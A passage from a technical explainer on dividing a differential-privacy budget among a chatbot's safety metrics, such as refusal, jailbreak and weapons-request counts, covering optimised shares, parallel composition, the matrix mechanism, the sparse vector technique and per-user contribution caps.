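| Minimum of 0.5 for weapons, rest equal | 0.50 | ±24 (0.1%) | ±24 (0.5%) | ±24 (1.2%) | ±24 (6.0%) | ±6.0 (15%) |
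| Least average relative error | 0.63 | ±130 (0.4%) | ±53 (1.1%) | ±34 (1.7%) | ±15 (3.8%) | ±4.7 (12%) |
| Least squared relative error | 0.75 | ±332 (1.1%) | ±100 (2.0%) | ±55 (2.7%) | ±19 (4.7%) | ±4.0 (10%) |
| Equal relative error | 0.89 | ±2,537 (8.5%) | ±423 (8.5%) | ±169 (8.5%) | ±34 (8.5%) | ±3.4 (8.5%) |

All errors in the table are 95 percent errors. Equal relative error works poorly here because it lowers the weapons error only from 10 to 8.5 percent, while raising the refusals error from 1.1 to 8.5 percent. If a model change then raised refusals from 30,000 to 32,000, the staff could not distinguish the rise from noise. The rule for least average relative error seems the best of the six for this service. Its fraud count is as accurate as under equal shares, its weapons error is a third as large, and the three largest counts stay within 2 percent.

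An optimised share can be too small. Under least squared relative error, refusals get 0.009, and they would get even less if the weapons count were lower. The agent study therefore sets a minimum share. It raises any smaller share to the minimum, divides the remaining budget among the other metrics by the formula, and repeats until no share is too small. With a minimum of 0.05, the refusals error falls from ±332 to ±60, and the weapons error rises only from 10.0 to 10.7 percent.

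The gain from optimising the split depends on how unequal the metrics are. Cormode and colleagues give an example with two small tables of counts, one with two cells and one with four. Splitting ε equally between them gives a total variance of 48/ε². The cube-root rule gives the smaller table about 4/9 of ε and the larger about 5/9, which lowers the variance by 4 percent to 46.2/ε². Combining the tables afterwards lowers it much further, to 34.6/ε², because the cells of the larger table add up to those of the smaller.

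The best split is far less equal for nested regions. *Differentially Private Spatial Decompositions* (2011), an early paper on maps, multiplied the budget by 2^(1/3) at each finer level, which follows the cube-root rule when a query uses twice as many counts at each level. Ko, Ziani and Fioretto (2025), in *Optimal Allocation of Privacy Budget on Hierarchical Data Release*, tested an optimised split on census data for Wyoming, which has one state total, 128 tracts and 20,975 blocks. Each resident is counted once at every level, so the three levels have to share the budget. The cube-root rule gives the blocks about 0.82 of it, compared with 0.33 under an equal split. In the experiment, the equal split had about four times the variance of the optimised one and ten times the squared bias.

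Replacing negative counts with zero causes the bias. This step uses no privacy budget, but it raises small counts on average, by e^(−Nε)/(2ε) for a true count of N. For the 40 weapons requests, with a budget share of ε = 0.2, the bias is less than a thousandth of a request. If the company broke that metric down by country at the same ε, each country with no requests would show an average of 2.5, and 200 such countries would add up to about 500 requests when the true total is zero.

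### Why the true counts must not set the shares

The last three rows of the table set the shares from the true counts, which the company must not do in practice. Under the rule for equal relative error, the shares for fraud and weapons are 0.0885 and 0.885. Anyone who sees them learns that the fraud count is exactly ten times the weapons count, and anyone who sees all the shares and knows one true count can work out the others. With 39 weapons requests in the log instead of 40, the weapons share would be 0.888. A reader could tell the two logs apart with certainty, so the release would not be differentially private for any finite ε.

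Ko and colleagues warn against this leak, but add that using the true statistics may be permissible if the company publishes only the total ε and keeps the individual shares secret. This seems to conflict with the definition of differential privacy, because adding or removing one conversation would still change the scale of the noise on every metric. For refusals, the scale would change from 847 to 866. The ratio between two Laplace densities with different scales grows without limit far from the centre, so the sum rule for ε no longer applies. The procedure might still satisfy some (ε, δ) guarantee, but the company would have to prove which one.

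Earlier releases are the best substitute. Last week's published counts already contain noise, so the company can use them to choose this week's shares without using more of the privacy budget. Ko and colleagues similarly chose shares for the 2020 census from a privacy-protected version of the 2010 data. A new service might start from public data, such as OpenAI's estimate for suicide and self-harm, which counts users rather than conversations but is close enough for a first guess at a weight.

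Rough guesses work well because each metric's share of the budget depends on the cube root of its weight, so even a weight that is wrong by a factor of four adds little error. Suppose last week's release put the weapons requests at 20, and this week the true number is 40. Under least squared relative error, the weapons weight is then four times too large, and the company gives weapons too large a share, 0.82. The weapons error is 9 percent, the fraud error is 6.7 percent instead of 4.7, and the refusals error is 1.6 percent instead of 1.1.

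A company with no earlier figures can run a small pilot to estimate the counts. If it uses 0.1 of its budget on all five counts equally, each pilot count has an error of ±150. That is accurate enough for refusals, jailbreak attempts and self-harm, but far too imprecise for weapons requests. Suppose the pilot gives the other four counts correctly and puts the weapons requests at 120, three times too high. Even with that mistake, using the remaining 0.9 gives a weapons error of 14 percent, compared with 37 percent with equal shares and no pilot, and 10 percent if the company had known the true counts without a pilot.

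The pilot could also return zero or a negative number for weapons, which would make the weight infinite or meaningless. *Optimizing Hierarchical Queries for the Attribution Reporting API* (Dawson, Ghazi and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by measuring relative error against the count or a fixed threshold, whichever is larger. With a threshold of 100, the example service would treat 40 weapons requests as 100, give them 0.61 of the budget and accept a 12 percent error.

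### A greedy method and its results

Dawson and colleagues at Google studied a system for the Chrome browser and Android phones that lets advertisers count the purchases that follow clicks on their ads. The counts are nested, so one purchase may count toward a campaign, toward that campaign in New York, and toward that campaign in New York on a Friday. For each click, the advertiser has 65,536 points to divide among these counts, and the system adds Laplace noise scaled to the full 65,536. Doubling the points on one level halves the noise there once the counts are scaled back, so an advertiser divides the privacy budget by dividing the points.

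The researchers did not use the closed formula, because they also reconcile the levels afterwards so that the Friday counts add up to the week. After that step, the error at one level depends on the shares of all the others. They used a greedy method:

1. Give every level a tiny share, and cut the rest of the budget into equal units, for example 20.
2. For each level, calculate how large the overall error would be if that level received the next unit.
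3. Give the unit to the level for which the error would be smallest, and repeat until no units remain.

For the example service, the method gives 14 of the 20 units to weapons requests, 3 to fraud and 1 to each of the others. This illustration uses squared relative error and the true counts. The weapons error is 10.7 percent, close to the exact optimum of 10.0 percent. The method works for any error measure the company can calculate, so it is more useful than the formula when metrics depend on each other.

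Dawson and colleagues tested it on two public data sets from the advertising company Criteo. The first holds about 16 million clicks from 90 days. They estimated the counts for the first 45 days with equal shares at ε = 1, used these noisy estimates to choose the shares, and measured the error on the other 45 days. They report that the optimised shares, together with the reconciling step, equalled or beat every alternative in every setting, and that these alternatives included equal shares and putting the whole budget on the lowest level.

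Dividing the budget well reduces error, but it can't make up for a total budget that is too small. At ε = 4, the typical relative error was still about 10 percent for a tree with five levels, with counts under 10 treated as 10. On the second data set, it ranged from 12 to 20 percent, depending on the tree and the threshold. The researchers describe the error as small at ε values around 16.

### Fixing the errors first

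A product sometimes requires a figure to have a certain accuracy. For such cases, *Accuracy First* (2017) reversed the usual order by having the analyst fix the accuracy and then look for the smallest ε that achieves it.

If the staff set accuracy targets in absolute numbers, they can calculate each metric's share of the budget by dividing 3 by its target. Suppose they want the weapons count to be within ±10, fraud ±40, self-harm ±100, jailbreak attempts ±250 and refusals ±1,000. The shares are then 0.30, 0.075, 0.03, 0.012 and 0.003, which total 0.42 and leave 0.58 of a budget of ε = 1 for other questions. A target of ±2 for weapons requests would need an ε of 1.5 for that metric alone, which exceeds the whole budget. The calculation doesn't use the log, so it leaks nothing, and the staff can discover such a problem before anyone touches the data.

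The company may care only about the overall error. For this case, Ko and colleagues find the smallest ε that keeps the weighted squared error within a limit. They also solve the problem with a fixed total ε. With plain Laplace noise, ε is divided among the metrics in the same proportions in both problems, and only the total differs. They estimated from Wyoming's 2010 data that a total squared error of 20,000 would need an ε of about 2, and the 2020 data gave about that error.

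Relative targets are harder because the company would need the counts to compute the shares. It would also need them to work out that an error of 10 percent on all five metrics would require a total ε of 0.85. *Adaptive Privacy Composition for Accuracy-first Mechanisms* (Rogers, Samorodnitsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple approach that starts with a lot of noise, checks whether the noisy count is large enough for that noise to be acceptable, and raises ε by some factor if it is not. Large counts pass early and use almost none of the budget. With a 10 percent target, refusals would pass at an ε of about 0.001.

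Rare metrics use a lot of the privacy budget under this approach because every attempt counts against it. If the weapons count goes through ε values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, the attempts use 1.55 in total. Noise reduction lowers this total by correlating the noise across attempts. The program in effect prepares the most accurate answer first, adds more and more noise to produce the others, and then releases them from noisiest to most accurate. The earlier releases reveal nothing about the log that the last one doesn't, so only the last counts against the budget, here 0.8. *Brownian Noise Reduction* (2022) does this with a continuous random walk, in which the stopping time determines the amount of noise.

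The resulting guarantee is ex-post privacy, in which the limit on the privacy loss depends on the published result, and δ is the probability that the loss exceeds that limit. A user whose data are in the log therefore cannot know the limit in advance. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (2025) notes that the usual definitions require a fixed bound, and it compares several generalised definitions that let the bound vary. If someone republishes the noisy count without its ε, readers cannot tell which limit applies.

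Rogers and colleagues restore a fixed total with a privacy filter, a rule that tracks the accumulated loss over all metrics and stops the analysis before it passes a preset (ε, δ). Staff can then choose each question and its accuracy after seeing earlier results, and can mix noise reduction with ordinary noisy counts. An older method, iReduct, also aimed at relative error but needed the whole batch of questions at the start. It added heavy noise to every count and then refined the ones that were too inaccurate. If all counts met the target early, some budget remained unused, and if the budget ran out, some counts missed the target. With the filter, staff don't have to guess the size of the batch, but the budget can still run out before every count meets its target. Staff who begin with the weapons requests and demand a 5 percent error will exhaust the budget before they reach the other four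 metrics.

### Error targets for decisions

When a metric matters only because it triggers a decision, the chance of a wrong decision is a better target than the size of the noise. *ProBE* (Lahjouji, He and Ghayyur, 2024) covers queries that combine several thresholds with "and" or "or". The user sets one limit for missed cases and another for false alarms, and the method finds the smallest ε that meets both.

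Suppose the example service wants to investigate any week with more than 60 weapons requests and more than 6,000 jailbreak attempts, and accepts a 5 percent chance of missing such a week. To make a miss less likely, it tests the noisy counts against lower thresholds, 50 and 5,500. A true count above 60 fails the test only if the noise is below −10. Laplace noise with budget share ε_i is below −u with probability ½e^(−uε_i), so limiting that probability to β_i requires ε_i = ln(1/(2β_i))/u.

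The 5 percent error allowance must also be divided between the two conditions. Giving each 2.5 percent uses a privacy budget of 0.306, with 0.300 for the weapons count and 0.006 for the jailbreak count. Optimizing with a Lagrange multiplier for the error allowance makes each share proportional to 1/u, which gives 4.9 percent to the weapons count and 0.1 percent to the jailbreak count. This reduces the total budget by a fifth, to 0.245, because most of the permitted error now goes to the weapons count, which needs more of the budget to be accurate. Lahjouji and colleagues make the general point that equal division can use more budget than necessary.

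The lower thresholds cause false alarms when a true count is just under the limit. Lahjouji and colleagues criticise two earlier systems for how they handle false alarms. APEx limits errors only for counts well away from the threshold, and MIDE guarantees a limit on missed cases but handles false alarms with a heuristic. ProBE includes limits on both missed cases and false alarms in its optimisation. Its weakness for monitoring is that it gives only a yes/no answer, so staff who later want to know how many weapons requests there were must spend more of the privacy budget on that count.

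### Rates need a denominator

All the metrics so far are counts, but staff often want rates, whose numerator and denominator may both depend on private data. Adding noise directly to a rate works badly because a single request can change the rate enormously, and the noise must be scaled to that sensitivity. For example, if the log held 30,000 refusals and one weapons request, there would be 30,000 refusals per weapons request, and a second weapons request would cut that to 15,000.

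*Differentially private ratio statistics* (2025) shows that dividing one noisy count by another does much better. Shoham and Ligett split ε equally between the numerator and the denominator. The probability of missing the true ratio by more than a given amount shrinks exponentially as ε times the denominator grows. When both counts were at least 50 and ε was above 1, the result was almost always within 0.1 of the true ratio. The division introduces a slight bias, usually a few percent of the ratio, which is negligible once ε times the denominator exceeds 10. They also tried adding noise to the logarithm of the ratio, but the error of that method does not shrink as the data grow.

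An equal split of a metric's budget between numerator and denominator is rarely best for a chatbot, because the denominator is usually much larger than the numerator. For refusals as a share of all conversations, the cube-root rule gives 91 percent of the metric's budget to the count of 30,000 refusals and 9 percent to the count of one million conversations.

The five rates can also share one denominator. The number of conversations is the same for each rate, so the company needs to publish it only once. A share of 0.01 gives that number an error of ±300 in a million, or 0.03 percent, and leaves 0.99 for the numerators. If the company instead treated each rate as a separate pair of counts and split the budget equally over all ten, each count would get 0.1 and the weapons rate would have an error of about 75 percent. Dividing by the published total is post-processing, so it uses no privacy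 budget. Any error in the total shifts all five rates by the same proportion and doesn't affect comparisons between them. If the company has already announced the total, it doesn't need to spend even the 0.01.

The denominator of a rate within a rare category is small, so measuring it accurately takes more of the budget. Suppose the model refused 36 of 40 weapons requests. If the two counts split the privacy budget of 0.75 that weapons requests receive under the allocation that minimizes squared relative error, the published rate will be within about 26 percentage points of the true rate 95 percent of the time. The true rate of 90 percent could be published as 64 percent, or as more than 100 percent.

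## When can several metrics be answered without dividing the budget?

The example service has to divide its budget of ε = 1 because one conversation can count toward all five metrics. If each conversation could count toward only one, the company could publish every count at the full ε of 1, with an error of ±3 instead of ±15. A company can also use less of its budget when some metrics are totals of others, or when staff only need to know which metrics have passed a threshold.

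### One label per conversation

Suppose the classifier gives every conversation exactly one label: refusal, jailbreak attempt, self-harm, fraud, biological weapons, or none of these. Removing a fraud conversation lowers the fraud count by 1 and leaves the other counts unchanged. In the product of ratios used to prove sequential composition, every ratio equals 1 except the one for fraud, which is at most e^ε. Releasing all the counts therefore uses only ε of the budget, however many labels there are.

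This rule is parallel composition. *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy* (2021) states that if the counts use different ε values, the total ε is the largest of them. The company therefore gains nothing by giving refusals a smaller ε than weapons requests, since the total is 1 either way. Breakdowns by country work the same way if each conversation belongs to one country. With 200 countries and five labels, the company could publish 1,000 counts, each to within ±3.

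The label must depend only on the conversation itself. Sorting conversations into topics by comparing them with each other violates this requirement, because adding one conversation can change the groups and move many other conversations between them. A label such as "the most suspicious 1 percent" fails for the same reason. The rule also protects only single conversations here, because a user with many conversations can appear under several labels and in several weeks.

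If a conversation may have two labels, removing it can change two counts, so each count gets an ε of 0.5 and an error of ±6. The error grows with the number of labels allowed per conversation, regardless of how many labels are on the list. With 100 labels and at most three per conversation, the error is ±9, compared with ±300 if the company divided the budget 100 ways.

Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues (2023), in *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions*, give an example with ambulances that each serve at most three hospitals. Publishing the number of ambulances available to every hospital has a total privacy loss of 3ε, however many hospitals there are. Hartmann, Bindschaedler and West (2022), in *On the Choice of Databases in Differential Privacy Composition*, consider a government that scores every hospital on its care of overnight patients. Nobody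 can be an overnight patient in more than 365 hospitals in a year, so at most 365 privacy losses add up. Their method also lets the analyst apply the tighter composition theorems to those 365 losses, which the parallel rule alone does not allow.

### What a single label loses

Conversations often fit several labels. Suppose 100 of the 400 fraud conversations are also jailbreak attempts. If the company files them under jailbreak, the fraud count falls to 300, an error of 25 percent, compared with the 3.7 percent that splitting the budget equally would have caused. If it files them under fraud, the jailbreak count falls from 5,000 to 4,900, an error of 2 percent. Filing each conversation under its rarest label distorts the counts least. By contrast, if the model refused 36 of the 40 weapons requests and the company filed those under refusals, only four would remain in the weapons count.

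Unlike noise, this error does not average out over time. If fraudsters begin to use jailbreaks more often, a company that counts conversations involving both only as jailbreaks will report a fall in fraud that never happened. Staff also can't see how many fraud attempts involved a jailbreak, which may be what they most want to know.

The company can keep the overlaps by treating each combination of flags as its own label. Five yes/no flags have 32 combinations, including no flags, and each conversation has exactly one of them, so all 32 counts can use the full ε of 1. The fraud count is the sum of the 16 combinations that include fraud. Its error is about ±11, because the 16 random errors partly cancel, compared with ±15 when the budget is divided equally among the five flags. Staff also get the count for each combination to within ±3.

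For weapons requests, an error of ±11 is still worse than the ±4.7 the company could get by giving them most of the budget. The method also beats equal shares only for up to six flags. With 20 flags there are over a million combinations, and each total would have an error of about ±2,000, compared with ±60 under equal shares. *An Adaptive Mechanism for Accurate Query Answering under Differential Privacy* (2012) notes more generally that the smallest counts are typically too small to estimate accurately.

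### Adding a record or replacing one

Parallel composition assumes that neighbouring logs differ by one added or removed conversation. If they instead differ by one replaced conversation, a fraud conversation can become a self-harm conversation. This changes two counts, and their combined ε can reach 2.

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues show that the rule can fail under replacement. Replacing a conversation never changes the total number of conversations, so a procedure that publishes the exact size of its input has ε = 0 under this definition. But if the company applies that procedure separately to the conversations under each label, replacing a conversation with one that has a different label changes two of the published counts. The result is not private for any finite ε. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that the rule still holds if the company promises protection only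 against replacements that keep a conversation's label.

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues also prove what the correct cost is. If each count is private under replacement for the log as a whole, the cost for separate labels is the sum of the two largest ε values. The company could give weapons requests 0.75 and every other label 0.25 and stay within a total of 1. The weapons count would then have an error of ±4, and the others ±12. With equal shares, the two definitions compare as follows for the five metrics:

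| Most labels per conversation | Error if neighbours add or remove a conversation | Error if neighbours replace one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3 | ±6 |
| 2 | ±6 | ±12 |
| 5 | ±15 | ±15 |

The definitions agree in the last row because replacing an unflagged conversation with one that has all five flags changes five counts, just as adding it does. Single labels still help under replacement, but they cut the error by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5.

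### Totals and sub-totals

Suppose the company extends its weapons metric from biological weapons to all weapons. The classifier assigns each request to one sub-type, and the log holds 200 requests: 40 for biological weapons, 60 for chemical weapons and 100 for other weapons. Staff want the total and the count for each sub-type.

If the company adds noise to all four counts, each request counts twice, once in its part and once in the total, so each count gets an ε of 0.5 and an error of ±6. The published parts also won't add up to the total. The company might get 204 for the total and 38, 57 and 97 for the parts, which add up to 192.

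204 and 192 estimate the same number, so the company can combine them, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The noise in the direct total has a variance of 8, and the noise in the sum of the three parts has a variance of 24. The direct total therefore gets three quarters of the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.75 × 204 + 0.25 × 192 = 201. That is 9 more than the sum of the parts, so the company adds 3 to each part and publishes 41, 60 and 100. The four figures now agree, and the variance of each has fallen from 8 to 6. This is post-processing, so it uses no privacy budget.

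*Boosting the Accuracy of Differentially Private Histograms Through Consistency* (Hay, Rastogi and colleagues, 2009) showed that making noisy counts agree in this way often makes them much more accurate. Dawson and colleagues extended the method to nested counts of any shape, such as countries with different numbers of regions. Their program works upward from the smallest counts to the total, combining estimates at each level, and then back down. They prove that no other unbiased weighted sum of the noisy counts has a lower variance.

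In the weapons example, the company would do better still to ask only for the three parts. Because they don't overlap, each can use the full ε of 1, which gives each a variance of 2. Their sum has a variance of 6, the same as the reconciled total. Also asking for the total makes the total more accurate only when there are more than three parts. With 30 sub-types, the sum of the parts would have a standard deviation of 7.7. Asking for the total and the parts and reconciling them lowers that to 2.8, but raises the standard deviation of each part from 1.4 to 2.8.

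### The matrix mechanism

The company has to choose which counts to add noise to, and these need not be the counts that staff want. Li, Hay and colleagues (2009), in *Optimizing Linear Counting Queries Under Differential Privacy*, turned this choice into a general method, the matrix mechanism. They call the counts that staff want the workload, and the counts that receive noise the strategy. The method has five steps:

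1. List the base counts, the smallest separate groups. For weapons requests, these are the three sub-types.
2. Write each wanted metric as a row of numbers that shows how often each base count enters it. The total is (1, 1, 1), and biological requests are (1, 0, 0).
3. Choose a strategy, a set of rows from which every wanted row can be computed.
4. Find the largest column sum in the strategy, ignoring minus signs. A column lists everything that one conversation affects, so this sum is the sensitivity. Add Laplace noise with a scale of the sensitivity divided by ε.
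5. Estimate the base counts from the noisy results by least squares, and calculate the wanted metrics from these estimates.

If A is the matrix of strategy rows and y the list of noisy results, the estimate in the last step is (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀy. In the weapons example, a strategy of the total and the three parts has a column sum of 2, and a strategy of the parts alone has 1. Counting the 32 combinations of flags is also a strategy.

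The method helps most when questions repeat each other, because averaging several noisy answers to one question is less accurate than asking it once with the whole budget. Li and colleagues point out that people who share a budget but work independently can easily ask for the same count. *Efficient Batch Query Answering Under Differential Privacy* (2011) attributes the gain to a good strategy, which removes repetition and so lowers the sensitivity, and to the least-squares step, which uses any repetition that remains.

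Finding a good strategy is difficult. Li and colleagues express the search for the best strategy as an optimisation problem that existing iterative methods can solve, but they know of no limit on the number of steps. *Optimizing Batch Linear Queries under Exact and Approximate Differential Privacy* (2015) reports that, without a δ, a practical version of the mechanism was often no more accurate than adding noise directly to the base counts. A company with five metrics can compare a few strategies by hand, so the search matters more for a dashboard with hundreds of overlapping breakdowns.

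### Alarms that share one budget

Sometimes safety staff only need to know whether a count has passed a threshold. Suppose the example service tracks 200 specific kinds of misuse, such as requests for fake invoices, and expects nearly all of them to stay below their thresholds. With equal shares of ε = 1, each count would have an error of ±600. The sparse vector technique makes the same comparisons far more accurately. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, give a version that works as follows for counts:

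1. Choose c, the largest number of alarms to allow, and divide the budget into ε₁ for the thresholds, ε₂ for the comparisons and, if staff want the size of each alarm, ε₃ for the counts.
2. Draw one random number from the Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε₁, and add it to every threshold.
3. Add fresh Laplace noise with scale c/ε₂ to each count, compare it with its noisy threshold, and publish only "above" or "below".
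4. Stop after the c-th "above".
5. If ε₃ is above zero, publish the count behind each alarm with new Laplace noise of scale c/ε₃.

The total privacy loss is ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃, whether the company checks 200 metrics or 20,000. The method always uses ε₁, and each alarm uses 1/c of the rest. Even in a week with fewer than c alarms, the company must count the full amount against its budget, so setting c higher than needed wastes some of it.

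Extra "below" answers don't increase the privacy loss because one random number, added to the thresholds, protects them all. Suppose an extra conversation raises all 200 counts by 1. The counts that were below their thresholds stay below if the thresholds also rise by 1. The random number has scale 1/ε₁, so shifting it by 1 changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁, and this single factor covers every "below" answer. Each alarm also requires a shift in that count's own noise, which adds another factor of e^(ε₂/c). There are at most c alarms, so these factors multiply to at most e^ε₂.

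If the company allows one alarm and sets ε₁ and ε₂ to 0.5, each comparison has a 95 percent chance of being off by less than about 8. Over 200 comparisons, some errors will be larger, so each threshold should be about 19 above the metric's normal count to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent. Doubling the number of metrics raises this margin by only about 1.5.

Allowing more alarms requires more noise. With c = 5 alarms and ε₁ equal to ε₂, the noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of 14.4, compared with 4 for one alarm. Lyu and colleagues minimise the variance by making ε₂ larger than ε₁ by a factor of c^(2/3), which lowers the standard deviation to 11. If neighbouring logs differ by a replaced conversation, the noise on each count must double, because one count can rise while another falls.

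### Errors in published versions

The sparse vector technique is easy to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues compare six versions, including their own, and find that four lack the privacy guarantee their designers claimed.

The algorithm in Aaron Roth's 2011 lecture notes publishes the same noisy count that it compared with the threshold. This reveals that the secret noisy threshold lies below that count, so the "below" answers now use privacy budget, and the procedure is not differentially private for any finite ε. *LightDP* (2016), which describes a tool for checking privacy proofs by computer, shows that drawing new noise for the published count repairs the flaw.

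Lee and Clifton's 2014 method for finding items that often occur together does not increase the noise on each count as c grows. For counts, its actual ε is (1 + 3c)/4 times the claimed ε. Lyu and colleagues say that c ranged from 50 to 400 there, so the actual ε was at least 37 times the claimed one.

Stoddard and colleagues (2014) and Chen and colleagues (2015) removed the limit on alarms, and Stoddard's version also adds no noise to the counts. Without that noise, the method isn't differentially private. Suppose one log has a fraud count of 59 and a self-harm count of 60, and replacing one conversation swaps the two counts. Both counts are compared with the same noisy threshold. If the threshold falls between 59 and 60, the first log gives "below" for fraud and "above" for self-harm. The second log can never give those answers, so anyone who sees them can rule it out.

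Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015), in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, had already argued that versions without a limit on alarms are not private for any finite ε. Lyu and colleagues agree with the conclusion but found a mistake in the proof: the same reasoning would also show that a correct version is not private. Because specialists have repeatedly made errors with this technique, a company should use a tested library instead of writing its own code.

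### What an alarm leaves out

Staff learn from an alarm that a count is above its threshold, but not by how much. In the one-alarm example, the company could set aside ε₃ = 0.5 to learn the count to within 6. This would halve the budget for the comparisons, so the safe margin would rise from 19 to about 37.

If staff know all their metrics in advance, Lyu and colleagues recommend the exponential mechanism over the sparse vector technique. It selects one metric at random, with probability proportional to e^(ε × count), so metrics with high counts are much more likely to be selected. To choose several, the company divides ε among the rounds and removes each selected metric before the next round. In their experiments, this found the highest counts more accurately than the sparse vector technique. A company could also rank metrics by how far each exceeds its threshold, without using more of the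 privacy budget. However, the exponential mechanism always selects a metric, even in a week when no count is near its threshold. The sparse vector technique remains the better choice when questions arrive one at a time.

### Predicting which questions will come

The matrix mechanism needs the whole list of questions at the start, but staff often think of new ones during the week. *LAPRAS* (Mundra, Sealfon and colleagues, 2026) combines planned and unplanned questions under one budget. The system predicts which questions staff will ask, for example from records of earlier questions, and answers those in advance with the matrix mechanism. When staff ask a predicted question, the answer uses no more budget. The system answers unexpected questions with separate Gaussian noise, using the remaining budget.

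The system must spread that remainder over an unknown number of unexpected questions. It assumes that it knows the total number of questions and that they arrive in random order. If the tenth unexpected question is the 31st of 100 overall, the system estimates that there will be 100 × 9/30 = 30 unexpected questions. If more arrive than it estimated, it answers them from a reserve, using half of what is left each time, and eventually stops answering. The researchers define four ways to divide ε:

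| Split | Predicted questions | First unexpected questions | Later unexpected questions | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Matrix-heavy | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Query-heavy | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Reserve-heavy | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

They report results only for the matrix-heavy and query-heavy splits. The main tests used 100 questions at ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, on census-style records (the Adult data set) and on location check-ins. The baseline adds independent noise to every answer. On the Adult data, the average errors were:

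| Share of questions predicted | Query-heavy | Matrix-heavy | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 202 | 369 | 187 |
| 30% | 120 | 201 | 193 |
| 50% | 89 | 123 | 192 |
| 80% | 81 | 77 | 199 |
| 100% | 43 | 14 | 193 |

The check-in data gave similar results. The query-heavy split is the safer choice unless the company can predict about 80 percent of its questions. Predicting questions that nobody asked did little harm.

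A second version re-estimates the number of unexpected questions each time one arrives. Its error was up to 40 percent lower than the fixed plan's when the system predicted more than half of the questions, but higher when predictions were poor. It also depends more on questions arriving in random order. When all the unexpected questions came first, its error on the check-in data at 70 percent overlap was 121, compared with 84 for the fixed plan under the query-heavy split. A chatbot company could easily face that pattern, since an incident can prompt a burst of new questions before the routine weekly ones.

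The comparison with independent noise overstates LAPRAS's advantage, because the baseline divides both ε and δ equally among the 100 answers and simply adds them up. Tracking the Gaussian noise with zero-concentrated differential privacy instead would give an average error of about 31 at the same ε and δ, without any predictions. On the Adult data, LAPRAS beat that figure only when it had predicted every question and used the matrix-heavy split. LAPRAS could use the tighter accounting too, which would lower its errors. The δ of 0.001 is also far too large for a log of a million conversations.

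## What if one person has many conversations, week after week?

The example service can publish many counts at the full ε of 1 when each conversation has only one label and one country. But the same person may ask about fraud on Monday, talk about self-harm on Thursday and come back every week for years. A guarantee for single conversations protects that person less with each conversation they add to the log.

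The worked examples so far take one conversation as the privacy unit, as does *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Google system for summarising chatbot use. Suppose one user has 100 conversations in a week, and an attacker wants to know whether that user is in the log at all. The attacker has to compare the log with a version that lacks all 100 conversations. Removing each one can change the probability of a published result by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all of them can change it by up to e^(100ε). This is group privacy, which *Differentially Private Continual Release with Relative Error* (2026) lists among the basic properties of differential privacy. If ε is 1 for each conversation, it is 100 for the user, which gives no meaningful protection.

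Real releases can come close to such bounds. Suppose one user is behind 100 of the 400 fraud conversations. The fraud count has a budget share of 0.2, so its noise has a scale of 5. An attacker who knows about everyone else expects a figure near 300 without this user and near 400 with them. If the company publishes 396, that figure is about 98 million times as likely with the user in the log as without. Even ten conversations, with a bound of 10, can raise an attacker's suspicion from 0.1 percent to as much as 96 percent. If the guarantee includes a δ, ten conversations at ε = 1 also multiply it by about 12,800.

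The alternative, user-level privacy, protects everything one user did. Two logs are then neighbours if removing all of one user's conversations from one log gives the other. Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform*, describe it as more meaningful than protecting single events, but much harder to sustain on data that keep arriving.

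### Capping what each user contributes

Under user-level protection, a plain count of conversations has no finite sensitivity, because one user may have any number of them. The company therefore needs a contribution cap, a limit on how many conversations or flags it counts per user. With at most 10 conversations per user in each metric and a privacy budget share of 0.2 per metric, the noise scale is 10/0.2 = 50 and the 95 percent error is about ±150. That error is 0.5 percent of the refusal count and 7.5 percent of the self-harm count. It is almost four times the count of 40 weapons requests, for which the published figure would be negative more than one time in five.

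The cap also introduces a bias. Suppose the 400 fraud conversations come from 211 users: one with 100 conversations, ten with 10 each, and 200 with one each.

| Cap per user | Fraud conversations counted | Lost to the cap | 95 percent error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | 189 | ±15 |
| 5 | 255 | 145 | ±75 |
| 10 | 310 | 90 | ±150 |
| 100 | 400 | 0 | ±1,500 |

A cap of 10 gives the lowest typical error here from bias and noise combined, but that error is still 29 percent of the true count. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes the same tradeoff and notes that a tight cap cuts off the tail of the distribution, where the data may be most interesting. The user with 100 fraud conversations, for example, may well be the one who matters most to safety staff.

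Capping each user's flags across all metrics together requires much less noise than capping each metric separately. If the company counts at most 10 flags per user in total, removing a user changes the five counts by at most 10 combined. Laplace noise with a scale of 10 then covers all five at ε = 1, and the error on each falls from ±150 to ±30. When a user has more than 10 flags, the company could keep the rarest kinds first, in an order it fixes beforehand, so that twenty refusals don't crowd out one weapons request. The choice may depend only on that user's own conversations, or removing one user could change what the company counts for another.

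The company also can't use the true data to choose the best cap, for the same reason that it can't set shares from the true counts. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), a study of advertising measurement, sets a new cap each day using a differentially private quantile, which uses some of the privacy budget. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) gives methods whose error is provably at most twice that of the best cap, provided the list of categories is fixed.

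To enforce any per-person cap, the company must know which conversations belong to the same person. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* points out that this conflicts with data minimisation, because the company must keep identifiers it could otherwise remove. The guarantee also applies to each account rather than each person, so the bound on privacy loss is three times as large for someone with three accounts.

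### Counting users instead of conversations

The company can avoid most of this by counting users with at least one flag. Removing a user lowers each of the five counts by at most 1, so the sensitivity per metric is 1 again. If the five metrics share the privacy budget equally, the error is ±15, as it was for conversations.

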